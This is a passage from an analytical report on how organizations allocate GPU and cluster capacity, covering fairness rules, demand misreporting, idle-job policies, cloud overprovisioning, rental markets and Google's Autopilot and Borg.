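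DRF's allocation can also be impossible when resources are split across machines. *Dominant Resource Fairness in Cloud Computing Systems with Heterogeneous Servers* (Wang, Li and Liang, 2014) divides the same 9 CPUs and 18 GB between two servers, one with 1 CPU and 14 GB and the other with 8 CPUs and 4 GB. Each server can run only one of A's tasks, so A cannot run the three that DRF allocates. The paper proposes a version for unequal servers in which users still gain nothing by lying, even if a group of them coordinate their lies.

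Stoica and Ghodsi report that by 2018 DRF had become the usual scheduler in Hadoop and Mesos, two widely used cluster systems, and that Twitter ran it on a cluster of around 10,000 machines. Some versions left resources idle or starved users when organizations applied them to departments that contained teams. According to Verma and colleagues, quotas reduced Google's need for a rule like DRF.

### When needs change from day to day

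The original analysis of DRF assumes that each user's needs are fixed, but needs on a real cluster change constantly. The scheduler can divide the machines again at every moment. Zahedi and Freeman (2026) show in *Credit Fairness* that with a single resource, this repeated max-min division remains strategy-proof when needs change but can be very unfair over time.

In one example, three users each contribute one unit of capacity for three rounds. Two of them want 2 units in every round, while the third wants nothing in the first two rounds and 6 units in the last. All three want 6 units in total, but the first two receive 4 each and the third receives 1, because the scheduler keeps no record of what the third user lent.

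The natural remedy is to keep a record of how much each user has received. Karma, a scheme Vuppalapati and colleagues presented at OSDI in 2023, does this. As Zahedi and Freeman describe it, Karma guarantees each user a chosen fraction of their own share in every round, then gives priority for the rest to those who have received the least so far. Users earn credits when others borrow capacity they have donated, and spend credits when they borrow.

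But a record of past use gives users a new reason to lie. Suppose three teams share 8 GPUs under the version of Karma with no guaranteed share, which favors whichever team has received the least in total. Team A wants all 8 every day, B wants all 8 on Monday and Wednesday, and C wants all 8 on Tuesday.

| Day | A, if A is honest | B | C | A, if A claims to need nothing on Monday | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
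| Monday | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 2 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Wednesday | 3 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Total GPU-days | 9 | 9 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 4 |

By going without on Monday, A appears underserved for the rest of the week and gains one GPU-day in total, while C, which did nothing wrong, loses two. Lying is risky, however. If C rather than B had come back on Wednesday, A would have received 10 GPU-days by being honest and only 8 by lying.

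Fikioris, Agarwal and Tardos analyze this kind of rule in *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands* (2022). They prove that with one resource, users never gain by overstating their needs. Understating them can increase a user's total allocation by at most 50%, and by about 41% in some cases. A user has to know everyone's future needs to find a lie that helps. With several resources, the limit depends on how differently users rely on each one, and the proof assumes that everyone needs some of every resource. CPU-only jobs on a GPU cluster would violate that assumption.

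*Multi-resource fairness* (2014) also finds that changing conditions make lying risky. In its example, which uses a different sharing rule, a user with one competitor can gain by making a false claim. If a second competitor of the same kind arrives, the lying user receives 1/2 instead of the 2/3 they would have received by being honest.

Karma is not fully strategy-proof, according to Zahedi and Freeman. They call a rule "credit fair" if users who lend capacity get priority in recovering it later, and they show that no rule that treats all users alike can be credit fair, strategy-proof and free of waste at the same time. Their own scheme, LendRecoup, gives up full strategy-proofness. Users cannot gain in the current round by lying, but they may gain in later rounds.

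These results concern capacity that the scheduler can reallocate every round. They show that lying about current needs on such a cluster would bring users only small or unreliable gains. They do not cover a training run that keeps its GPUs for three weeks, or a rule that takes GPUs away when a counter reads zero.

### Rules that cancel jobs on idle GPUs

Some operators monitor allocated GPUs and cancel jobs that leave them idle. On HiPerGator, the University of Florida's supercomputer, an automated system ends a job if any of its GPUs stays at 0% utilization for an hour, according to UFIT Research Computing's *Idle GPU Policy and Guidance*. The university currently exempts its L4 GPUs.

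The rule catches forgotten sessions and jobs whose owners requested a GPU by mistake and never use it. It also affects people doing useful work, such as a researcher who may have a language model produce answers on a GPU and then spend two hours evaluating them on CPUs. The university advises such users to split the work into separate jobs, each starting when the previous one ends. It asks people who work interactively to close their sessions when they stop and request new ones when they return. If the queue is long, a user who follows that advice can lose the rest of the day waiting.

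Some programs make an idle GPU look busy. The university forbids users from running something just to keep a GPU from being idle, but UFIT Research Computing reports that some have run fake workloads anyway. It suspends their accounts for two weeks, and their sponsor has to acknowledge the violation and take responsibility for preventing another. After a further violation, the university refers students to its conduct office and staff to their department head, dean or personnel office, and permanently bans users from outside the university.

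The best evidence that people fake GPU use comes from UFIT Research Computing, because it runs the machine it describes and had enough reason to set penalties. But it does not report how many users it caught, how it caught them or how many GPU-hours they wasted.

A 0% threshold is easy to evade because almost any activity passes. Raising it would make faking activity harder but would also end legitimate jobs. On Princeton's cluster, half of all jobs averaged less than 5% utilization, and many of those were presumably doing what their owners wanted.

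Penalties deter faking only if the operator can detect it, and utilization figures alone will not reveal it. Suppose that a user who gives up a GPU has to wait two days for another, and that a user caught faking loses 14 days. If *p* is the probability of getting caught, faking saves time on average when

(1 − *p*) × 2 > *p* × 14

or when *p* is below one in eight. The threat of a conduct hearing will put off many people at much lower odds.

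### Burning tokens at Amazon

A similar problem arose at Amazon when employees competed on how much AI they used. An internal leaderboard called Kirorank ranked staff by their activity on Kiro, Amazon's AI platform for software developers. Some employees gave AI agents unnecessary tasks to move up the ranking, as Tilo (2026) reports in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*. The practice has become known as "tokenmaxxing", after tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process and that companies often count to measure AI use. Amazon dropped the leaderboard in May 2026 after concerns about computing costs, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*.

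Like the users at the search company, the employees created pointless work to raise a number that others took as a sign of useful activity. They were not hoarding, because they were not trying to keep a machine, but pointless agent tasks also occupy processors that somebody else might be waiting for.

In October 2026, Amazon published guidance for its software engineers. Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, calls token counts and similar measures "deeply flawed" and warns that they could raise costs if managers turn them into targets. Under the guidance, engineers who find that AI does not help with their work should document the reasons and tell their manager, which gives them an honest alternative to inflating their token counts.

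Amazon still uses the measures. Terkowitz writes that they correlate well with the results that matter, and expects this to continue for some time. The correlation may be real, since teams that deliver more software could well use more tokens. But the correlation is a weaker argument for judging individuals by their token counts, because people who know they are judged this way can raise their counts without delivering anything.

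Under the guidance, managers are to check whether the output of the heaviest tenth of AI users has risen in line with their use. This is a partial check. It would expose an engineer who uses many tokens and delivers nothing, if the manager can measure output well. Counting code changes would not be enough, because AI agents can produce those in bulk too. Tilo reports that Amazon has also adopted a measure of how many engineers regularly use AI to write useful code, alongside a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. The weekly target at least gives nobody a reason to run agents all night, since one session should be enough to meet it.

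The evidence for tokenmaxxing consists of press reports. Amazon said the leaderboard was a trial version, not an official tool, and one of its senior vice-presidents asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". Neither statement shows how many people inflated their counts.

### Why nobody has a rate

No study found so far measures how common gaming is, whether as a share of users, jobs or GPU-hours. Google's 20% is the closest figure, but it counts small requests, an unknown share of which were accurate. The figure of about 3% of GPU time on untouched GPUs, taken from traces, does not measure gaming either, because fake work counts as use.

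An operator could estimate the rate of fake jobs with a random audit. It could pick 200 jobs and ask each owner to show what the job had produced. If 10 owners had nothing to show and no plausible account of what they had tried, the rate would probably be between 3% and 9%. The operator would have to promise not to punish anyone, or the owners of fake jobs would make up results.

The effect of a utilization target might also be visible in the logs. If a company requires 80%, and many more teams are at 81% than at 79%, some of them are probably responding to the rule. But the team with 100 machines in the example could reach about 80% either by returning 38 of them or by adding busy loops. To find out which it did, the company has to check whether the team now holds fewer machines.

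## Unused GPUs and oversized instances in cloud accounts

A team that gets its GPUs free loses nothing by leaving them idle, but a cloud customer pays for every hour. Rojas (2026), in *A single idle cloud server racks up almost $4,000*, puts the on-demand price of a server with eight top-tier Nvidia GPUs at about $55 an hour, and AWS charges the same rate for a reservation that nobody uses. Suppose a team leaves such a server idle from six on Friday evening until nine on Tuesday morning, because Monday is a holiday. That is 87 hours:

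87 × $55 = $4,785

The "almost $4,000" in the article's title is the cost of the server for three full days. A server that is idle half the time wastes about $241,000 a year. Companies monitor smaller expenses than that, so it is puzzling that so many cloud GPUs seem to be used so little.

### Why customers pay for idle machines

The company pays the bill, but the people who decide how much to rent may never see it. Suppose a platform team, which runs shared machines for the rest of the company, reserves ten of these servers because two product teams asked for five each. Each product team then uses only two. Under AWS's default rule for shared reservations, each product team pays $110 an hour for its two servers, and the platform team pays $330 for the six idle ones. The product teams have no reason to ask for less, because their bills show no waste. According to Rojas, companies argue repeatedly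 over who should bear this cost.

Many companies also don't know what they get for the money. For its *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), the technology news outlet VentureBeat surveyed 102 people in September 2026 about their organizations' AI infrastructure. Only 22% said they rigorously tracked the return on it, and 10% had a figure their finance team had reviewed. This is weak evidence about idle GPUs, since a company can know what its GPUs cost without knowing what they earn.

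Some of the waste comes from software that rents machines automatically. Many companies run their cloud programs with Kubernetes, open-source software that spreads programs over a group of machines. Developers specify how much processor time and memory each program needs. Cast AI, which sells software for cutting cloud costs, says in its 2026 report that developers request too much so that their programs don't slow down or crash, then copy the same settings into templates for new programs and rarely revisit them. An autoscaler, a program that adds machines when needed, rents enough to cover these requests, even if the programs use much less.

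Cast AI's figures suggest that these padded requests are the smaller part of the problem. Average CPU utilization in its sample was 8%, and "overprovisioning", the gap between what customers rent and what their programs request, was 69%. If both are shares of rented capacity, programs request 31 of every 100 rented CPUs and use 8. Padding accounts for 23 idle CPUs, and no program requested the other 69. For memory, the same reading gives 21 units requested and 20 used, which leaves almost no padding. Most of the waste would then come from renting machines that are too big or half empty. A likely reason, which Cast AI mentions, is that the standard autoscaler chooses from a preset list of machine types, often picks one larger than the programs need, and packs programs so loosely that many machines are neither well used nor empty enough to shut down.

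A cloud machine can be too big even when its program uses only one GPU. Cast AI found that hardly any of the organizations let programs share a GPU. One customer, the online learning company ALLEN Digital, ran seven models on GPU machines that stayed on all day for occasional requests. Moving them onto shared GPUs saved 20% at first, and total savings passed 70% after the company also switched to smaller machines. Sharing accounts for only part of the savings, because the company also moved half of its production capacity to cheap spot machines. Vendors also pick their best cases to publicize.

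Customers may also keep idle machines as insurance, because they doubt they could rent them again. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October 2026 that AWS's capacity was largely sold out through 2027, according to Reuters' *Amazon cloud capacity sold out through 2027, CEO Jassy says* (2026). He was referring to "all the big chunks", and AWS always keeps some capacity for on-demand customers, according to The Information's *AWS Largely Sold Out Of Capacity Into 2028, Jassy Says*. A customer who gives up one server might therefore get another within the hour, while one who gives up 500 might wait more than a year. But even small customers can't rely on getting a replacement, since engineers who discussed the remark reported trouble getting ordinary on-demand machines, according to InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026).

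The alternatives are not much better. Blake (2026) reports in *AI Hardware Survey* that companies that ordered Nvidia's B200 GPUs in May 2026 faced a wait of 12 to 18 months. In Cast AI's sample, fewer than 2% of GPUs were spot machines, mainly because cloud providers had almost none to offer. Spot supply improved in early 2026, but only for low-end GPUs such as Nvidia's T4, and its reliability varied by region. A T4 spot machine had a better than 90% chance of running for 24 hours without interruption in AWS's Paris region, but a less than 20% chance in Frankfurt or northern Virginia.

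Discounts can make idle capacity a good bargain. If on-demand machines are available, a long-term commitment, billed for every hour, is cheaper only when the customer needs the machine for more than this share of the time:

committed price ÷ on-demand price

Suppose a one-year commitment cuts the server's price from $55 to $33 an hour. The commitment then saves money for any team that needs the server more than 60% of the time. A team that needs it for 70 hours out of every 100 pays $3,300 with the commitment and $3,850 without it, so it saves $550 even though the server is idle for 30 hours. Once the team has signed, switching the server off at night saves nothing.

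Finally, some machines are idle because nobody remembers to switch them off, though this probably isn't the main cause. In TechNewsWorld's article, Debo Ray of DevZero describes a cluster with 96 GPUs at 23% utilization, and reports that teams wait for GPUs without knowing that their own company has idle ones. Cast AI found that GPU use swings widely over the day and differs between weekdays and weekends. Use of forgotten machines would stay flat, so these swings suggest that customers rent enough GPUs for their busiest hours and leave them running through the quiet ones.

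### Cast AI's 5%

Average GPU utilization in Cast AI's sample was 5%. The company collected data from tens of thousands of Kubernetes clusters on AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud (TechNewsWorld reports 23,000), with GPU readings from January 2025 to April 2026. It used only readings from before each organization turned on Cast AI's automation, so its product did not affect them. Few academic studies can match sixteen months of measurements from working systems.

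The sample is weaker evidence about companies in general. It consists of organizations that later used cost-cutting software, and companies that seek out such software probably waste more than most. It also leaves out companies' own data centers and neoclouds, the specialized GPU clouds where AI developers rent many of their GPUs. Cast AI also gains customers if readers find the number alarming.

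Cast AI also describes its 5% both as an average across clusters and as an average for the whole fleet, but the two could differ a great deal because an average across clusters gives small clusters the same weight as large ones. For example, nine clusters might have 8 GPUs each and use them at 2%, while the tenth is the best cluster in Cast AI's report, with 136 of Nvidia's H200 GPUs at 49%. The average over the ten clusters would be less than 7%, but the average over all the GPUs would be 33%.

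The meaning of 5% for any one GPU depends on the counter, because a GPU at 5% on a finer counter might be answering requests all day. Alibaba's engineers, who had no such product to sell, measured a median of 6% for online inference on a fine counter. The research clusters in the earlier sections averaged between about 20% and 30%, but they did more training, which keeps GPUs busier. A figure near 5% is therefore believable for cloud accounts that mostly serve models to users, but too low for GPUs in general.

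Cast AI concludes that organizations have roughly 20 times as much GPU capacity as their programs consume at any moment, but they could not necessarily return 19 of every 20 GPUs, because a program may need far more capacity in short bursts than it uses on average. *Poor resource utilization leaves AI capacity idle amid shortages* (Stevens, 2026) reports that ScaleOps, which like Cast AI sells software for using idle capacity, saw one customer's AI agent program go from zero to 42 CPUs in less than a minute and then fall idle again. If a burst like that lasted one minute in every twenty, the 42 CPUs would be 5% busy on average, but the program would still need all of them during the burst. Other programs could use the CPUs between bursts, but the customer could not simply give them up.

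Gil (2026), in *2026 State of Kubernetes Resource Optimization*, compares the 5% average with the cluster at 49% and attributes almost all of the tenfold gap to technique. That claim is too strong, because the better cluster may have had steadier work. The argument about cost from Gil, Cast AI's president, is stronger. If 5% is the share of time that a GPU is busy, then at $55 an hour for eight GPUs, each busy GPU-hour costs $138, compared with $14 at 49%. Some services are worth $138 per busy GPU-hour to a company, but processing a batch of documents that could wait is not.

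Cast AI also disputes the idea that padding makes programs safer. On one cluster, programs ran out of memory and crashed 40 to 50 times per measurement interval despite generous requests, because developers had padded the wrong programs. After Cast AI's software adjusted each program's request, the crashes almost stopped and the cluster needed half as many CPUs. We can't tell how often this happens from one cluster that the vendor chose, and running out of memory is a different risk from losing access to GPUs.

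### VentureBeat's 79%

In VentureBeat's surveys from July, August and September 2026, 79% of respondents said that their GPUs were idle at least half the time, according to 机器之心's *意外！79%企业GPU利用率竟不足一半* (2026), a Chinese account of the three surveys. The 385 respondents worked at organizations with at least 100 employees or were consultants to such organizations. The monthly figures ranged from 77% to 81%, which was the September figure. September's figure covers only organizations that run AI in production, so the 79% is probably based on fewer than 385 answers.

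If the 385 people were a random sample of companies, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. But that margin doesn't account for any differences between people who answer a technology outlet's survey and everyone else, and the steady monthly results could mean that the same kind of person answers each time.

VentureBeat's respondents also gave opinions, whereas Cast AI measured GPU use. Gil told TechNewsWorld that almost none of Cast AI's customers had realized how little they used their GPUs. If that is typical, many of the respondents were guessing, and the consultants among them were guessing about other organizations' machines.

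"Idle" is also ambiguous. 机器之心 equates GPUs that do nothing half the time with GPUs whose average utilization is 50% or less, but a GPU that runs constantly at 40% meets only the second description. The survey is therefore good evidence that many people who buy or run AI systems think they have more GPU capacity than they use. It neither confirms nor contradicts the 5% figure, because a GPU that is idle "at least half the time" could be busy for 5% or 50% of the day.

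Among the respondents with GPUs idle at least half the time, 70% planned to add, expand or replace an AI platform within a year. "Platform" covers much more than GPUs, so these plans aren't necessarily stockpiling. Of those with such plans, 90% were considering public clouds or companies that sell access to models, and only 8% were considering a private cluster. According to 机器之心, many companies bought GPUs out of fear during the earlier shortage, then found that their staff preferred the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which customers can't run on their own machines. It adds that some of the idle GPUs may be deliberate reserves for busy periods, and that some of the new platforms may replace old ones.

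### Rising prices, sold-out clouds and servers for rent

In January 2026, AWS raised the price of its H200 Capacity Blocks, which are advance bookings of GPUs for a fixed period, by about 15%. Cast AI calls the increase a break with two decades of falling prices. Rojas reports a second rise of about 20% in July, which would bring the total increase to 38%. Higher prices make idle capacity more expensive, but they also give customers who expect another rise a reason to book early and keep what they have.

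AWS's capacity can be sold out while many of its GPUs are idle. Jassy was describing contracts, so his statement resembles an allocation ratio and doesn't indicate how much the GPUs are used. He also had reason to stress demand, because he had told investors in July that capacity would fall short in 2026 and probably in 2027, even after Amazon had raised its planned spending for the year to about $220 billion (Millward (2026), in *Amazon Q2 Earnings*). Customers who hear that the big blocks are nearly gone may hurry to reserve one.

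Six weeks after Jassy's remark, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that GPU rental brokers had described AI startups trying to rent out servers they no longer needed. *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute* (McKay, 2026) reported that, according to one broker, a well-known startup was doing this although its main business brought in tens of millions of dollars a month. Another broker expected AI companies to rent out their GPUs between training runs. Anthropic had also recently taken over spare capacity from SpaceX's AI unit.

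The evidence on GPU rental prices is mixed. Multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell by 30% to 40% within a few weeks, according to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs from about $15 per GPU-hour to between $10 and $12, but Elon Musk said prices for large training clusters were still rising. Hourly rents for the B200, a Blackwell GPU, fell by 8.8% between November 8 and 24 on the index of Ornn, a GPU rental marketplace.

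Before that dip, the price of a B200 on the same index rose from $6.38 to $8.92 an hour in the three months to early December, according to Сизов's *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026). The research company SemiAnalysis recorded a smaller rise, from $5.52 to $6.62. *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (星島日報, 2026) reports that rents for the older H100 rose by nearly 60% in a year, though tight credit may explain part of the increase.

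Hourly GPU rents and three-year contract prices can move in opposite directions because rents depend on current demand and contract prices depend on expected demand. McKay points out that the indexes also rely mostly on neoclouds and provide little information about AWS and the other large providers.

The resales may reflect hoarding by AI developers and a partly imaginary shortage, but they may also have other causes. McKay suggests something close to hoarding, that the GPUs may be in the wrong hands rather than too numerous. However, new US export rules took effect in November, and capacity that had served Chinese customers came back on the market at the same time. Companies also had trouble raising money and finishing data centers, which reduced demand for chips. Some sellers may have been using their servers until their plans changed. The accounts come from brokers, most of them anonymous,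 and nobody has counted the servers.

### What resale does to the case for holding

A customer who has committed to a GPU for a year loses nothing more by leaving it idle, unless somebody else would pay to use it. If others would pay *r* dollars per GPU-hour, keeping *n* GPUs idle for *t* hours costs the customer *r* × *n* × *t* in lost rent. As before, let *p* be the probability that the customer will need the GPUs in that time, and *W* the loss from not having them. Renting them out is better when

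*r* × *n* × *t* > *p* × *W*

Suppose a company expects to leave eight GPUs idle for 30 days and could earn $28,800 by renting them out at $5 an hour each. If there is a 20% chance that it will need them, and being without them would cost $50,000, keeping them has an expected value of only $10,000. The company should rent them out, although it would keep them if resale weren't possible. Over the long weekend, the rent would be at most $3,480, and few brokers could find a tenant for 87 hours. Resale therefore suits gaps of weeks or months, such as the time between training runs, better than idle nights.

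The same opportunity also makes it safer to rent too much. In the newsvendor calculation, a spare GPU-hour costs its price minus whatever the team can get for it. Suppose the earlier team, which needs 60 GPUs on average with a standard deviation of 20, pays $6 per GPU-hour and loses $54 for each GPU-hour it lacks.

| Resale price per GPU-hour | Net cost of a spare GPU-hour | GPUs the team should commit to | Spare GPUs on average |
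|---|---|---|---|
| No resale | $6.00 | 86 | 27 |
| $3.00 | $3.00 | 92 | 33 |
| $4.50 | $1.50 | 99 | 39 |

With a good resale market, the team holds 13 more GPUs than it would without one. This does little harm if others get the spare GPUs, though they then depend on the team for them and pay the price it sets.

The table assumes that the team can rent out every spare hour and take the GPUs back the moment it needs them. A tenant with a six-month contract will not return them whenever the team gets busy, so the team can rent out only the GPUs it is confident it won't need, and its reserve for peaks stays idle. Alibaba's Standby scheme can lend out that reserve because it evicts the borrower within a minute.

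Falling prices also affect customers who signed contracts when prices were highest. A company that pays $6 per GPU-hour and rents the GPU out for $4 loses $2 an hour, but it would lose $6 by leaving the GPU idle. If it expects plenty of cheap capacity next year, it has little reason to keep idle servers, and each one it releases makes capacity easier for others to get. It may keep paying for them if it expects the shortage to return, especially if its contract doesn't allow it to rent them out.

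## What makes holders give capacity back

Falling rental prices may persuade some cloud customers to give up idle servers, but an organization with a long queue can't wait for prices to fall and has to change its own teams' incentives. In the weekend example, a team's decision to keep idle GPUs depended largely on the hourly price of holding them (*h*), the number of hours (*t*) and the loss from having to wait to get them back (*W*). Charging for reserved capacity raises *h*, guaranteeing its quick return lowers *W*, and software that ends idle jobs limits *t*. Automatic sizing and central review take part of the decision away from the team. Operators have tried all five methods, but few of them measured the results carefully.

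### Charging for what teams reserve

Google charges its teams for the CPUs and memory they reserve, whether or not they use them, and each request also counts against the team's quota. Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues (2020) report in *Autopilot* that charges and quotas both help but have "only limited effect", because the harm from running short usually far outweighs the savings from asking for less. When a machine is busy, Borg slows down programs that exceed their CPU limits, and it can kill programs that exceed their memory limits.

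Usage records from eight Google clusters in May 2019 fit this account. Tirmazi, Barker and colleagues (2020) found in *Borg* that production jobs used only about 30% of the CPU capacity and about 65% of the memory they had requested, although teams paid the full internal price for them. Requests were closer to actual use in a cheaper class with weaker guarantees. This doesn't mean that high prices cause waste, because production jobs include the services Google's customers use directly, so their owners lose most from a shortage and have the most reason to reserve too much.

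When a shortage does that much harm, a moderate change in price has little effect on how much a team reserves. The team in the newsvendor example needs 60 GPUs on average and reserves 93, because a missing GPU-hour costs it 19 times as much as an idle one. If the organization doubles the price and the harm from a shortage stays the same, the team's best reservation falls only to 86. To bring it down to 60, the organization would have to multiply the price by 19. A charge works better on capacity that protects the team very little, such as the 18 extra GPUs the team reserved when it paid only a tenth of the idle cost.

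"Limited effect" is the judgment of Google's own engineers, who don't compare their clusters with one where quota was free. Without the charge, teams might have requested far more.

Users can respond to a charge by moving work to a cheaper class, which is usually what the operator wants. But price isn't their only concern. According to Tirmazi and colleagues, much of the work in Google's free class moved to a batch class with a low charge between 2011 and 2019. An internal auction would raise the price only when machines are scarce, but it would also make access less certain, which many holders fear.

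### Letting software choose the size

Autopilot, which Google runs on top of Borg, sets the size of each request for the user. It adjusts the number of copies of a program and the CPU and memory limits of each copy. This makes a small request safer, because Autopilot raises the limit again when use rises, and nobody has to monitor it.

The software sets these limits from past use. Google's monitoring system takes a reading from each task about once a second and condenses the readings into five-minute summaries. The simpler of Autopilot's two methods then gives recent summaries more weight than old ones:

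weight = 2^(−age ÷ half-life)

Autopilot gives past use less weight as it ages, with a half-life of 12 hours for CPU and 48 hours for memory. For a batch job, which can tolerate occasional slowdowns, the CPU limit is the weighted average of past use. For a service that has to answer quickly, the limit covers 90% or 95% of the load. For most jobs, the memory limit covers all or nearly all of the recent peaks, because a task that runs out of memory stops. Autopilot then adds a safety margin, typically 10% to 15%, and applies the highest recommendation of the past hour.

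Suppose a batch job has used 8 CPUs for weeks and then drops to 4. A user who set the limit by hand might leave it at 10 for a year. The automatic limit is the average plus a 10% margin. After 12 hours, the old and new readings have equal weight, so the average is 6 and the limit is 6.6. After 24 hours the limit is 5.5, and it keeps falling toward 4.4.

Autopilot's second method, based on machine learning, runs many variants of this calculation and picks the one that would have worked best for the job in the past. It scores each variant on how often use exceeded the limit, how often use stayed below it, and how often the limit changed, since a change can force tasks onto other machines. The first two resemble the costs a newsvendor balances. But Google's engineers, rather than the team that fears a shortage, decide how much a shortage matters compared with idle capacity.

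Rzadca and colleagues measured the results in a sample of 20,000 jobs by "slack", the share of a job's requested memory that it doesn't use. Among jobs with manual limits, slack averaged 60% when Borg enforced the limits strictly and 46% when it enforced them only if the machine ran low on memory. Among jobs under Autopilot, it averaged 31% with the simpler method and 23% with machine learning. The usual comparison of 23% with 46% is therefore between the better automatic method and the better group of manual jobs.

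Those groups may have differed in other ways. Small jobs used Autopilot by default, for example, and some owners may have kept manual limits because Autopilot handled their jobs badly. The researchers therefore followed 500 jobs that switched to Autopilot in the same month. Average slack fell from 75% in the month before the switch to 20% in the month after, and stayed low the next month. The unused memory shrank from the equivalent of 1,870 machines to 162.

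The 500 jobs also failed less often after the switch. The number of days on which a job ran out of memory at least once, added up across all the jobs, fell from 348 in a month to 48. If the owners had been holding only the memory they needed for protection, taking most of it away should have caused more failures. Many of the old limits were probably out of date, since owners of 10,000 manually managed jobs changed limits only 334 times in a month. Much of the memory that owners seem to hold as insurance may therefore come from settings nobody has revisited, and software can reclaim it without requiring owners to take a risk.

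Tirmazi and colleagues found a similar difference for CPUs in their 2019 records. Autopilot cut the gap between a task's limit and its peak use by more than 25% for the vast majority of jobs. Two of the researchers worked on both papers, and the comparison is again between jobs that may differ in other ways. Google ran randomized trials only on small groups, because moving a large production job to Autopilot required its owner's consent.

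Autopilot worked, but Google still had trouble getting teams to accept it. Google first added Autopilot's recommended limit to the dashboard that teams already used, so that owners could see what it would have done with their jobs. Google then gave owners notice and a chance to refuse before turning Autopilot on for all new jobs and for existing small ones, those with limits of up to about ten machines in total. Hardly anyone complained. Some large services had spent years refining their own scaling rules, so Google let them plug those rules into Autopilot. Within three months, custom rules managed 13% of the resources in Google's fleet. Even so, one team blamed Autopilot for its crashes for several weeks before it found a bug in its own program. By 2020, jobs under Autopilot accounted for more than 48% of the fleet's resource use.

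Owners can also restrict how far Autopilot may move a limit, and a nervous owner could use this to keep the old excess capacity. In the 2019 records, jobs with these restrictions had more slack than fully automatic jobs but less than manual ones. An owner could instead run pointless work to raise the recommended limit, but at Google the team would then pay for the larger reservation.

It's unclear how much of this would carry over to GPUs. Autopilot can trim a CPU limit by a tenth, whereas most schedulers assign GPUs whole. Adjusting the number of copies would carry over better. It could cut a service from ten copies of a model to the four its peak load requires. But Google's teams use this feature cautiously. About three-quarters of the jobs that use it keep the highest number of copies recommended over the past two or three days, so they hold capacity for the daytime peak all night.

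### Lending with a right to take back

Google's older response to overbuying was to oversell low-priority quota so that other jobs could use the machines that production jobs left free. Borg preempts those jobs when the owner of unused production quota needs the machines, so the owner doesn't have to wait in the queue.

Borg also lends out capacity that running tasks have requested but don't use. When a task starts, Borg sets its estimate of the task's needs to the full request. After five minutes, it lowers the estimate slowly toward actual use plus a safety margin, and it raises the estimate quickly if use goes up. Low-priority tasks can use the difference between the request and the estimate. If a production task requests 10 CPUs, uses 3 and has a margin of 1, the estimate falls to 4 and Borg can lend out 6. When an estimate proves too low, Borg slows down or kills low-priority tasks,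 but not the production task. Verma and colleagues report that about 20% of the work on a typical cluster ran on reclaimed capacity.

They also describe a four-week trial that began on a live cluster in November 2013. Engineers kept the usual settings in the first week, cut the safety margin sharply in the second, used a medium margin in the third, and returned to the usual settings in the fourth. In the second and third weeks, Borg's estimates were closer to actual use, and tasks ran out of memory slightly more often. Google decided the gain was worth it and adopted the medium margin on other clusters. By May 2019, according to Tirmazi and colleagues, requests on the eight clusters they studied totaled well over 100% of the clusters' CPU and memory capacity.

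Before Google improved the separation between programs, some users inflated their requests to leave less room on the machine for other programs, which could slow theirs down. Borg kept a safety margin, so it could reclaim only part of the surplus. A few users asked for machines of their own. A promise to return reclaimed capacity quickly would not have changed their minds, because they weren't guarding against a shortage. Google dealt with the cause by having the operating system keep each program within its own share of the machine.

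Runway, a company that trains video-generation models, lends out whole GPUs. Kafonek and Dorsey (2026), in *No Idle GPUs*, explain how it does this with Kueue, an open-source program that controls which jobs may start on a Kubernetes cluster. Teams with critical work have reserved queues, each with a fixed number of GPUs. Other jobs go into a default queue, which has few GPUs of its own but can borrow any that the reserved queues aren't using. The two engineers give this example:

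| Queue | GPUs reserved | GPUs in use | GPUs the default queue can borrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 80 | 64 | 16 |
| Team B | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Team C | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| Total | 152 | 88 | 64 |

If team C then submits a job for 32 GPUs while the default queue is using all 64, Kueue suspends jobs in the default queue until enough GPUs are free. It suspends the lowest-priority jobs first and, among jobs of equal priority, those that have run for the shortest time.

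Kueue lends out unused GPUs automatically, so the owner doesn't have to decide to release them. Getting them back usually isn't instant, and it can take 20 to 30 minutes for the jobs borrowing them to shut down and the owner's job to start. That is still short enough to change most decisions. In the weekend example, waiting 30 minutes instead of two days cuts the expected loss from releasing the GPUs from $1,200 to about $13. A service that has to grow within seconds would still need its own GPUs.

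Teams whose jobs run in the default queue can lose work because of the guarantee. If a job on 64 borrowed GPUs saves its work once an hour, an eviction destroys 32 GPU-hours of work on average. Runway therefore had to get its researchers to save progress often and write programs that restart cleanly. The guarantee fails if the total promised across the queues exceeds the number of GPUs the company has, so an automatic check blocks any settings change that would cause this.

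A team that dislikes the 30-minute delay could still keep others from borrowing its GPUs by leaving an idle job running in its reserved queue, because Kueue counts the GPUs that admitted jobs have requested even when those jobs are idle. Alibaba's Standby rebates address this case by paying holders to pause such jobs.

Kafonek and Dorsey report that the system raised GPU utilization by more than 20 percentage points, to about twice what they consider normal in the industry. They don't give the starting figure or say which counter they used to measure utilization. Lending is designed to increase the share of GPUs assigned to jobs, so it could easily explain the whole gain if that share rose from 60% to 80%. A 20-point rise in the share of active processing units would be much more impressive.

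### Finding idle jobs and ending them

A rule that ends idle jobs limits how long a user can hold a GPU without using it, whatever the price or the length of the queue. Nvidia describes a more flexible version of the University of Florida's rule in *Making GPU Clusters More Efficient with NVIDIA Data Center Monitoring Tools*, an account of the research clusters it runs.

Nvidia's engineers first had to define waste. They matched readings from each GPU with the scheduler's records and counted a job as idle only when a GPU had done nothing for a full hour. They chose an hour because many useful jobs pause to download software, load data or save their progress. The GPU readings came from a coarse counter, which they plan to replace. The causes they found included programs that needed only CPUs, jobs that had stalled without ending, and interactive sessions that users had left open.

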